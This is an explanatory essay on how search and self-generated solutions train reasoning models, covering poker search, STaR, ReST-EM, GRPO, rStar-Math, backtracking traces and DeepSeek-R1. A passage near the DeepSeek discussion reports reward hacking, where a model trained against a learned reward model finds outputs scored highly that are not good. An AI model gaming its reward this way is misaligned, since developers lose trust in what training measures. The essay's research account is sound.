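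Hidden cards make search harder in poker than in Hex. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell it, gaining 50 cents if it shows heads and losing 50 if it shows tails, or make the second player guess the side for a dollar. The second player should guess heads only a quarter of the time, because a first player with heads can do well by selling. Swapping the sale values changes the right proportion to three-quarters, even though the guessing game is the same. A poker program therefore can't solve the rest of a hand as if it were a separate game. When it recalculates its strategy, it gives the opponent the option of taking a payoff estimated from the blueprint instead of playing on, which keeps the new strategy consistent with the rest of the game.

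Brown and Sandholm tested the method on three simplified versions of hold'em, two with betting up to the flop (the first three shared cards) and one with betting up to the turn (the fourth). They measured exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than an optimal one against a perfect opponent, so lower is better. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, and those for search use their strongest version.

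| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the small flop game, search made 200 buckets almost as good as 30,000, so it replaced a table nearly 150 times larger. In the large flop game, interpolating between the published results gives a factor of a little over 100.

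The figure of 100,000 most likely comes from the turn game, where 200 buckets with search did far better than the largest table without it. Estimating how large a table would match search means extending the trend beyond the data. If exploitability keeps falling as a power of the number of buckets, the table would have to be about 180,000 times larger. If it falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in buckets, the table would have to be only about 2,300 times larger. Brown and Sandholm measured only the first hundredfold increase.

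Table size also has an upper limit. The turn game has about 55 million situations for each sequence of bets, so a table 276,000 times larger than the smallest would have a separate entry for every situation, and errors from grouping hands would disappear. In the flop games, the limit is a factor of about 6,400, so a factor of 100,000 isn't possible.

### Why poker gives a much larger figure

At the Hex rate, making up for a 100,000-fold cut in training would take about 760,000 times as much search. The poker figure instead compares a program that searches with one that only looks up its move in a table, so it measures the benefit of adding search but not how that benefit grows with more search. The figure is also stated as a 100,000-fold increase in both the model and its training, although the published comparison varied only the number of buckets.

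According to an automatic summary of one of Brown's talks, TwinMind's *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, the program originally took 10 milliseconds to make a decision. Thinking for 20 seconds is 2,000 times longer, which at the Hex rate would replace about a 640-fold increase in training. According to the same summary, Brown also cited a 2021 paper in which ten times more thinking had about the same effect as ten times more training, which is close to what Jones measured.

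The gap probably exists mainly because enlarging the poker table helped so little. In the turn game, a hundred times more buckets only halved exploitability, so matching any large improvement would take an enormous table. With 200 buckets, the program had to treat an average of 276,000 different situations alike, which a search could immediately tell apart. A neural network can already respond differently to each position, and in Hex it improved quickly with more training.

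The measures also differ. Exploitability is measured against an opponent who finds every weakness, so a flaw that ordinary opponents would rarely notice can greatly raise a coarse table's exploitability. The Hex ratings come from matches against other trained players.

The search in poker also took a lot of computation. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* reports that Libratus, the program that beat four leading professionals in 2017, took 3 million core-hours to train and ran on 1,200 processor cores. If all of them worked on a decision for 20 seconds, it used nearly 7 core-hours, or about 1/450,000 of the training computation. That is practical in a match, but generating 450,000 such decisions as training data would have taken as much computation as the original training.

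## How are a language model's own solutions turned into training data?

In Hex and Go, the expert was a tree search, and the rules of the game determined the winner. The expert for a language model is usually much simpler. The developer samples several solutions to an exercise from the model, discards those with the wrong final answer and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, here with the same next-token objective as pretraining. The model combined with the filter is the expert, and the model alone is the apprentice.

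### From STaR to ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew on expert iteration to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They put ten worked examples in the prompt to show GPT-J what to write, had it write one solution to each question, and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned GPT-J on these, used the fine-tuned model to attempt all the questions again, and repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

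The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the dataset. STaR addresses this with hints, a method Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. Suppose the model incorrectly answers a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out. It then receives a second prompt with "grocery cart" marked as the correct choice and generates reasoning that leads to that answer. The training example leaves out the hint, as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

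On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%, but it had learned to answer without writing any reasoning. The comparison therefore favours STaR and is weak evidence that self-training can replace a thirtyfold increase in size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers, and hints added just 0.6 points. STaR didn't work with the smaller GPT-2, even on addition, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

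STaR generated one solution per question, because sampling with more randomness produced more bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) generated 100 per question in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled solutions from the fine-tuned models. They removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original models on the human and sampled solutions together. This method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, amounts to a single round of the loop.

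The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model didn't improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). It got 89 of every 100 samples right, but its samples contained only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, compared with 5.3 for the smallest model. Pooling solutions from several models raised the smallest model's score to 49.3%. Variety seems to have mattered more than the number of correct samples, and keeping duplicates made little difference to the scores.

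Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning with Google's larger PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks, and fine-tunes the original model on those that pass. After three rounds, the largest model scored 41.9% on MATH. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so sampling again from an improved model helped slightly more than taking more samples from the original. Most of the gain came in the first round. In coding, the second round made the model worse, probably because it had overfitted to the small set of tasks.

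Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's solutions with training on human ones, using one solution of each kind per question for the same 5,000 or so questions. The model's solutions worked better, which they suspect is because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. ReST-EM doesn't use hints, which produced many more solutions with false reasoning in their early tests.

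### What the filter does to the probabilities

Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model writes trace $y$ for problem $x$, and let $p(x)$ be its success rate, the total probability of all correct traces. Keeping only the correct ones gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^{+}(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]}{p(x)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct trace and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has two correct traces, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01, and the other 0.95 falls on wrong ones. After filtering, the two have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The first is still four times as likely as the second, because filtering scales the probabilities of all correct traces by the same factor. A network that imitated $\pi^{+}$ perfectly would always solve this problem. Real networks fall short of that, and the important measure is their performance on other problems.

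This kind of imitation is closely related to the policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method that directly increases the expected reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p(x)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The first step of fine-tuning on filtered traces follows

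$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{+}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p.$$

For a single problem, the two directions are the same. Across problems that each supply the same number of traces, they differ in weighting, because dividing by $p$ gives more weight to hard problems. If a developer instead keeps every correct sample, the number of traces from each problem is proportional to $p$, which cancels the division and restores the plain policy gradient.

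After the first step, a policy-gradient method keeps drawing new samples from the changing model, whereas fine-tuning makes many passes over traces from the old one. Singh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because constantly resampling from a large model takes a lot of compute. They derive their method from expectation-maximisation, a classical statistical method in which each round, if computed exactly, never worsens the objective. As with policy iteration in games, this guarantee doesn't hold when the sample is limited and the network is imperfectly trained.

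### What failures add

Reinforcement learning can also use the wrong attempts. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

Correct traces now have weight $1-b$ and wrong ones $-b$, so training makes the wrong ones less probable. Subtracting $b$ would make no difference with unlimited samples, but with only a few it makes the gradient estimate less noisy, especially when $b$ is close to the success rate.

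Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known current method, sets $b$ to the average reward of a group of attempts and divides each reward's difference from $b$ by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight passes, it gets a weight of $+2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.38$. If seven pass, each success gets $+0.38$ and the one failure gets $-2.65$. Fine-tuning only on successes would use the seven correct attempts, which the model can already produce, and discard the failure.

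Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that the plain policy gradient maximises the average success rate $p$ across a set of problems. Averaging over the correct samples for each problem comes close to maximising the average of $\log p$, and GRPO comes close to maximising the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A small rise in success rate on a problem solved 5% of the time counts ten times as much as the same rise on one solved half the time under the logarithm, and 2.3 times as much under GRPO. Davis and Recht see no theoretical reason to prefer either to the plain average, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all three.

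The experimental evidence on whether to train on failed solutions is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO, whose main advantage came from dropping questions on which every attempt failed. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concluded that training needs both successes and failures, with successes sharpening correct patterns of reasoning and failures encouraging exploration. Failures matter most when the check can prove an answer wrong but not right, as with an incomplete set of software tests. For such cases, Xu, He and colleagues trained on failures alone in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), and improved pass@k over other methods in code, logic and mathematics. Failures can also be used to train a verifier, as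 in V-STaR, a successor to STaR that improved test accuracy by 4% to 17%, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) recounts that research moved towards reinforcement learning after the release of the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), most pipelines still combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected traces. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a typical order for a small model, which first learns from text by several larger models, chosen according to the difficulty of the task, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches the model a usable format and gets it to solve some problems, so that reinforcement learning has something to reward.

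### Why easy problems take over

Suppose a developer draws 64 samples for each of three problems, which the model solves 50%, 5% and 0.1% of the time.

| Success rate | Correct traces, on average | Share of the dataset | Chance of at least one | Samples needed for 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 90.7% | nearly 100% | 80 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 9.1% | 96% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.2% | 6% | 40,000 |

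The easiest problem supplies nine-tenths of the data, although the model has the least to learn from it. The hardest problem will most likely supply no traces, and reweighting can't fix this because it only adjusts the traces already in the data.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used synthetic dataset. It contained no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. These problems were the largest group in the original set but accounted for only 10.5% of the synthetic solutions.

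The simplest remedy is to cap the number of solutions kept per problem. ReST-EM keeps at most ten, which in the example would cut the easiest problem's share to about 75% and raise the middle one's to 24%. But a cap adds no solutions for the hardest problem, so Tong and colleagues kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions or they reached a limit on attempts. In a second version, the target rises with the problem's failure rate, up to 192 solutions for the hardest. With datasets of about 590,000 examples each, both versions produced better models than ordinary rejection sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions could solve over 90% of a set of MATH problems at least once in a few hundred attempts, so more sampling could produce most of the missing traces.

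However, this requires a lot of sampling, and in the example 98% of all samples would go to the hardest problem. Tong and colleagues point out that a developer only has to do the sampling once and can then train many models on the dataset. A very low success rate may also mean that the answer key is wrong, in which case continued sampling will eventually find a trace that reaches that wrong answer.

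### Searching over steps: rStar-Math

Sampling whole solutions wastes compute when the model makes an early mistake and keeps writing. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead applies tree search to individual steps. The policy generates several possible next steps, each with a short explanation and Python code, and the search discards any step whose code doesn't run. It chooses among the rest with the UCT formula used in Hex.

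When a path reaches a final answer, the search adds $+1$ to the total of every step on it if the answer is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong. A step's value is its total divided by its number of visits. For example, a step that led to seven correct answers and three wrong ones has a value of $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Guan and colleagues ran 16 of these searches, called rollouts, per problem and fine-tuned the policy on the two correct solutions whose steps had the highest average value.

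They also used the values to train a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step. Sixteen rollouts are too few to say whether a step is worth 0.4 or 0.5, but they can usually separate good steps from bad ones. So the verifier learns from pairs of steps that follow the same earlier steps, one leading to a correct answer and one to a wrong answer. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{good step}) - r(\text{bad step})\big),$$

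where $r$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability. The loss depends only on which step scores higher and by how much, so the verifier never has to reproduce the noisy values. Guan and colleagues call it a process preference model. From the third round on, it gives each new step a starting value, which steers the search before any answers have come in.

Guan and colleagues ran four rounds on 747,000 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems the search solved in each round and the resulting models' scores on MATH and on AIME 2024, a harder competition. In the search columns, the preference model picks the best of 8 solutions for MATH and of 16 for AIME.

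| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, policy alone | AIME, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 58.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 3.3% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 16.7% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 26.7% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

With 64 solutions to choose from, the final system reached 90.0% on MATH, matching OpenAI's o1-mini. Most of the improvement in the search scores came from the preference model. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy and replaced only the preference model with the fourth-round version, the MATH score rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. The better policy added another 2.4 points. Coverage was wider in round four partly because they allowed up to 128 rollouts on problems that the first 16 had not solved.

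The traces were also better training data. Fine-tuning the original model on them gave 78.4% on MATH, compared with 73.4% for ordinary rejection sampling with a learned verifier and 69.6% for a dataset of GPT-4 solutions. The comparison didn't control for the computation used to produce each dataset, so part of the five-point lead over rejection sampling may come from a larger search.

Guan and colleagues say they achieved the result without distillation from a stronger model, which is hard to accept for round one because its solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model that scored 75.3% on MATH. Round one accounts for 10.8 of the 19.6 points the policy gained on MATH. The later rounds did more than copy the larger model, since the policy eventually outscored it on MATH and AIME, though not on the AMC 2023 competition.

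The paper also reports large gains for three other models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. Because of limited computing resources, Guan and colleagues did not put these models through the four rounds. They trained them on the fourth-round traces of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used its preference model to guide their searches. The traces were therefore useful to other models, but only Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved through its own repeated search. An earlier project, *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), used no solutions from a larger model. It started from questions and answers alone, with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and ran three rounds of tree search before the gains became small.

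### Which model should write the solutions?

Developers have usually taken solutions from the strongest model available to them. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether a weaker model's solutions make better training data when both models use the same amount of compute. Google's Gemma2-9B can write three solutions with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for one, because it has a third as many parameters. They sampled 30 solutions per MATH problem from the small model and 10 from the large one, kept those with correct answers, and trained three models on each dataset for the same number of steps.

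Training on the small model's data gave better results in all three cases, by 2% to 5.8% in relative terms. The small model had solved 6% more of the problems and produced more than twice as many different correct solutions per problem. More of its solutions reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, but the models trained on them did not do this more often. When Bansal and colleagues drew equal numbers of solutions from both models, the large model's data was better, so the small model's advantage comes entirely from the number of solutions.

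The gap was larger between two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bansal and colleagues didn't know the models' sizes, so they spent the same amount on each, which bought 35 solutions from Flash for each one from Pro. Training on Flash's solutions gave results 10.9% to 31.6% better than training on Pro's. Prices reflect commercial decisions as well as computing costs, so this result is more useful to a customer than to a developer comparing compute.

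At equal compute, Gemma2-9B yields more correct solutions than the larger model only if its success rate is more than a third of the larger model's. If the rates on a problem are 15% and 30%, 30 attempts by the small model give 4.5 correct solutions on average, while 10 by the large model give 3. At 1% and 5%, the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the large model is the better source. Bansal and colleagues found the small model ahead at every difficulty level of MATH, but its lead in problems solved narrowed as the budget grew. In coding, with the larger budget, the large model's data was better for one of the three trained models. Without an answer key, Gemma2-9B's data was slightly worse than the larger model's, whether another language model judged the solutions or no one filtered them. Flash's solutions remained better training data than Pro's in both cases.

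Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023. Their 33-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own solutions, but it did when trained on pooled solutions from four smaller models, which took about as much compute to generate.

Later comparisons of teachers have mostly measured their quality without matching compute. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer tasks than the older Gemini 3 Pro on four of six websites, and that teachers did better when they thought for less time. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, did match compute, but they compared two kinds of solution from one teacher, which answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so for the same compute a developer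 could train a larger model on short answers. Training on the reasoning traces was the better use of compute only for open-ended tasks and for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a mixture with 25% to 50% reasoning traces gave most of the improvement with much less compute.

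## Should a model learn from the winning solution or from the whole search?

Gwern proposed cutting the dead ends from a transcript and training the next model on what remains. STaR, ReST-EM and rStar-Math likewise fine-tune only on successful solutions. A developer could instead train on a record of the whole search, including the mistakes, so that the model also learns how to look for an answer.

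### One puzzle, two traces

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a very small case, which is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The clean solution is 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10. A depth-first search, which follows each line to its end before trying another, goes like this:

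1. 2 × 5 = 10 leaves 3 and 10. Both 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 miss the target, so the search returns to the start.
2. 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 5 and 6. Both 5 + 6 = 11 and 6 − 5 = 1 miss, so it returns again.
3. 2 + 3 = 5 leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 reaches the target.

The clean trace shows which operations work, but not what to do after a poor choice. A model trained only on clean traces must get every step right or start again. The full trace also shows how to check a result, abandon a failed approach and go back. But next-token training treats the mistakes like any other text, so the model also learns to make them, such as starting with 2 × 5.

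The full trace has eight operations instead of two, plus the text that keeps track of the remaining numbers, so it takes at least roughly four times as much compute to generate or train on. The gap is wider for harder puzzles. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows a four-number puzzle that takes three operations in a clean solution and 31 in a search. With five numbers, a search can reach 60,000 tokens.

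### Stream of Search

Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter language models from scratch on four-number puzzles, for the same number of steps. One learned from 500,000 clean solutions and the other from 500,000 searches by twelve simple programs. Only 57% of those searches had found an answer, but the model trained on them solved 51.3% of puzzles with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions.

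The search-trained model had to do the arithmetic and keep track of its position without an outside program. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace and scored slightly below the average of the programs it had imitated. Three rounds of STaR, which trained the model further on its own successful searches, added about 5 points, and a reinforcement learning method added about 6.

The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the original search had failed. Another of the twelve programs could solve some of those puzzles, so the stricter test is the puzzles that none of the twelve could solve. The models solved about 4% of these, which suggests that they had learned to do slightly more than the programs they were trained on.

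The main comparison gave each model one attempt, and the search-trained model's attempt could be much longer. The clean model could have used the same compute for several attempts.

### When backtracking loses

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared a backtracking model with a direct model at equal inference compute. The backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model, trained only on clean solutions, made many short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. The direct model did better on Countdown at every compute budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

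Long traces take more compute per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. By Qin and colleagues' formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes their Countdown model about 40% more compute than eight traces of 512 tokens. But short attempts need a verifier that can pick out the right one. When Qin and colleagues instead chose among the direct model's answers by majority vote, it did about as well as with a single attempt. Needing a verifier is not a problem in Countdown, where solutions are easy to check, but it would be for many real questions.

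The backtracking model also imitated the depth-first search that generated its training data too closely, and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles. That search had solved only 57% of the training puzzles. The direct model, by contrast, solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't improve its Countdown score, while the direct model did improve with size, so imitating a weak search can waste the extra capacity of a larger model.

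Writing out every step also seems to have made the model less likely to work things out internally. Qin and colleagues trained a version on traces that skipped the last step of each line, and it solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102 for the original and roughly level with the direct model. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* starts from the same problem, that search traces help a model generalise but can make it waste compute when it answers.

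Sudoku probably favours backtracking because its solutions are much longer than Countdown's. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations, while the Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 empty cells. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes three steps without a mistake 73% of the time, but fifty steps only 0.5% of the time. With that many steps, returning to the last sound position is a better strategy than starting over.

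Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth of each game. When they chained two Countdown puzzles together, the direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. Filling in ten more cells on the Sudoku boards reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but gave no clear result at 17 million.

After reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same Countdown puzzles, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test set, well above the 57% success rate of the search it had first copied. It also followed that search less closely than before. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, solving just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. Traces that contain mistakes may thus be a good starting point for further training even if they are poor examples to imitate.

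### How many mistakes to keep

A developer can train a model on traces that keep only some of the search's dead ends. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built traces with a fixed number of dead ends, each followed by a return to the last sound point. They fine-tuned small models on these traces and then applied reinforcement learning.

On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B ended at 38.9% after training on traces with no wrong turns, 69.7% with one, 60.8% with two and 32.4% with three. On ARC-1D, a set of easier pattern puzzles, traces with no wrong turns gave the best result, 90.1%. On Sudoku, both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B did best with five wrong turns. The 7B model rose from 11.8% with none to 32.1% with five, then fell to 28.0% with ten. The 3B model scored zero with one and with ten, so some of these runs were unstable and the exact optimum is uncertain. The broad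 pattern, that more backtracking in the traces helps on harder puzzles, agrees with Qin and colleagues' results on depth.

Some of the benefit may come from the form of the traces rather than their content. In a related experiment with short traces the model wrote itself, Cai and colleagues found that even traces with wrong answers could improve later reinforcement learning on some tasks.

### ASTRO: search traces in ordinary mathematics

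Countdown and Sudoku have exact rules and simple moves, but in *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on mathematics problems in ordinary language. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to build a search tree for each problem. In each of 32 iterations, the model proposed eight next steps and completed the solution sixteen times from each one, for up to 4,096 completions per problem. The share of a step's completions that reached the right answer determined its value.

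To turn a search tree into text, Kim and colleagues selected a path that passed through wrong answers before reaching a right one. In one example, the path runs to a wrong answer at node 68, returns to node 16, where the wrong and right branches split, and continues to the correct answer at node 96. A language model then rewrote the path as continuous reasoning, with phrases for doubting a result and backtracking. This produced about 36,000 training solutions.

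Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these solutions for one pass, then applied reinforcement learning with a check on the final answer. The starting scores below are calculated from the gains they report.

| Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| After fine-tuning on search traces | 69.6% | 55.0% | 13.3% |
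| After reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

Most of the gain on MATH-500 and AIME came from reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues trained a control model on the same problems without the backtracking, and it did worse after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The control matters because a newer model wrote the traces, so some of the improvement might have come from copying a better teacher. Here, as in Countdown, the recorded mistakes seem to have been most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

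Kim and colleagues chose Llama because they wanted to know how to get a model to check and revise its work when it didn't already do so. Most open attempts to reproduce o1 had started from models that did this before any reinforcement learning.

### Why explicit tree search lost ground

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. When the model was announced, many people expected something like AlphaZero for language, partly because Noam Brown was working on search at OpenAI. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 learns to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when it isn't working. It also reported that a model trained to improve its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people.

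Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, argued that o1 simply writes one long chain of thought. The newsletter had earlier guessed that o1 used a reward for each step and a shallow search while answering, but the later essay argued that neither was necessary. For example, OpenAI's plot of accuracy against thinking time could come from sampling many answers and sorting them by length. In the newsletter's experiments, unusually long reinforcement learning with rewards only for final answers had produced a model that repeatedly stopped to check its work.

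The essay was an informed guess about o1, but DeepSeek soon showed that such a method could work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to GRPO. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. Nobody supplied worked solutions or search traces. Over 10,400 steps and more than five million attempts, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

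R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training and more often revisited earlier steps and explored alternatives. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, answer length and scores both jumped. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to search inside its own text. The chain of thought records the search, and the model controls when to backtrack.

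However, the training may be strengthening habits the model already had. Cai and colleagues interpret the evidence this way. In their own runs without preparatory traces, a small Qwen model backtracked on Countdown, but haphazardly, often redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the error.

Tree search is harder to apply to language than to Go, partly because a line of reasoning has no natural unit that counts as one move, whereas a Go program has a fixed list of legal moves. The Interconnects essay also doubted that a language model could reliably produce one step at a time while the search branched and checked each step. rStar-Math got around this by attaching code to every step, which suits mathematics better than most subjects.

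A tree search also has to judge partial solutions, either by completing the solution many times from each step, as Kim and colleagues did, or by training a process reward model. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or whole answers, because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning with them leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that the reward model scores highly even though they aren't good. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek used learned rewards for general questions without a checkable answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use encouraged hacking.

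This is consistent with rStar-Math's success with a learned preference model. That model only guided the search, and solutions still had to match an answer key to become training data. A model trained with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps has much more opportunity to exploit a flawed judge.

Reinforcement learning also makes better use of its samples. ASTRO's tree search could require thousands of completions to produce one training trace, whereas GRPO uses every attempt in a group for training unless they all get the same reward. The comparison isn't exact, because R1-Zero's attempts could be very long. Qin and colleagues' experiments also suggest that imposing a particular search procedure can limit a model's performance until reinforcement learning lets it depart from that procedure.

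DeepSeek still used selected traces to train its released model, R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected solutions, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

### What an outside search can still supply

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. In Cai and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 0.9 and the right format earned 0.1. Without training on traces beforehand, the model's average reward stayed at 0.1, because it had learned the format but was solving essentially no puzzles. It therefore couldn't produce correct traces to learn from. A conventional solver could produce as many as needed, and after training on traces with five wrong turns, the model solved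 28.9% of the puzzles.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, make a broader case for explicit search. A model that generates its own training data is limited by its own errors. A game-playing program can become far stronger than the language model trained on its traces, and the information about each move in those traces can be checked against the rules of the game. The researchers trained language models on records of search in board games and tested whether this improved the models' performance in mathematics.

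Molfetta and colleagues trained one expert each for Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a small game called Tic-Tac-Chess. The experts belong to the family of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of built-in rules. To get varied positions, the researchers began each game with up to eight random moves, then had the expert play both sides with 50 simulations per move.

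A program turned each search into a short comparison. It kept the expert's move, at most one alternative (the one with the most visits) and at most one reply by the opponent. It contrasted the two moves only if the expert's was better by at least 0.05 in estimated value or led to a better final result. It then replayed the moves under the real rules, rejected the record if the expert's move failed and dropped any other illegal branch. In a typical trace, column 4 is described as better than column 7, and the opponent's reply in column 1 as not ending the game. The trace omits the search's numerical values, so the language model learns which move the search chose but often very little about why.

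The full dataset has about 15,600 examples. Four-fifths are requests for a move, and the rest are factual questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

Molfetta and colleagues trained on the traces in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, called on-policy self-distillation, the model sees only the board and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the same model also sees the search trace and gives its own probability for each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ towards the copy's probabilities $q$ by reducing

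$$\sum_u q(u)\,\log\frac{q(u)}{p_\theta(u)},$$

where $u$ runs over all possible next tokens. The model thus gets advice on the answers it actually writes, instead of having to copy an expert's text.

As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the second method with explanations from a rule bot, which picks moves by fixed rules and does no search. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

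| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on search traces | Self-distillation, rule bot | Self-distillation, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
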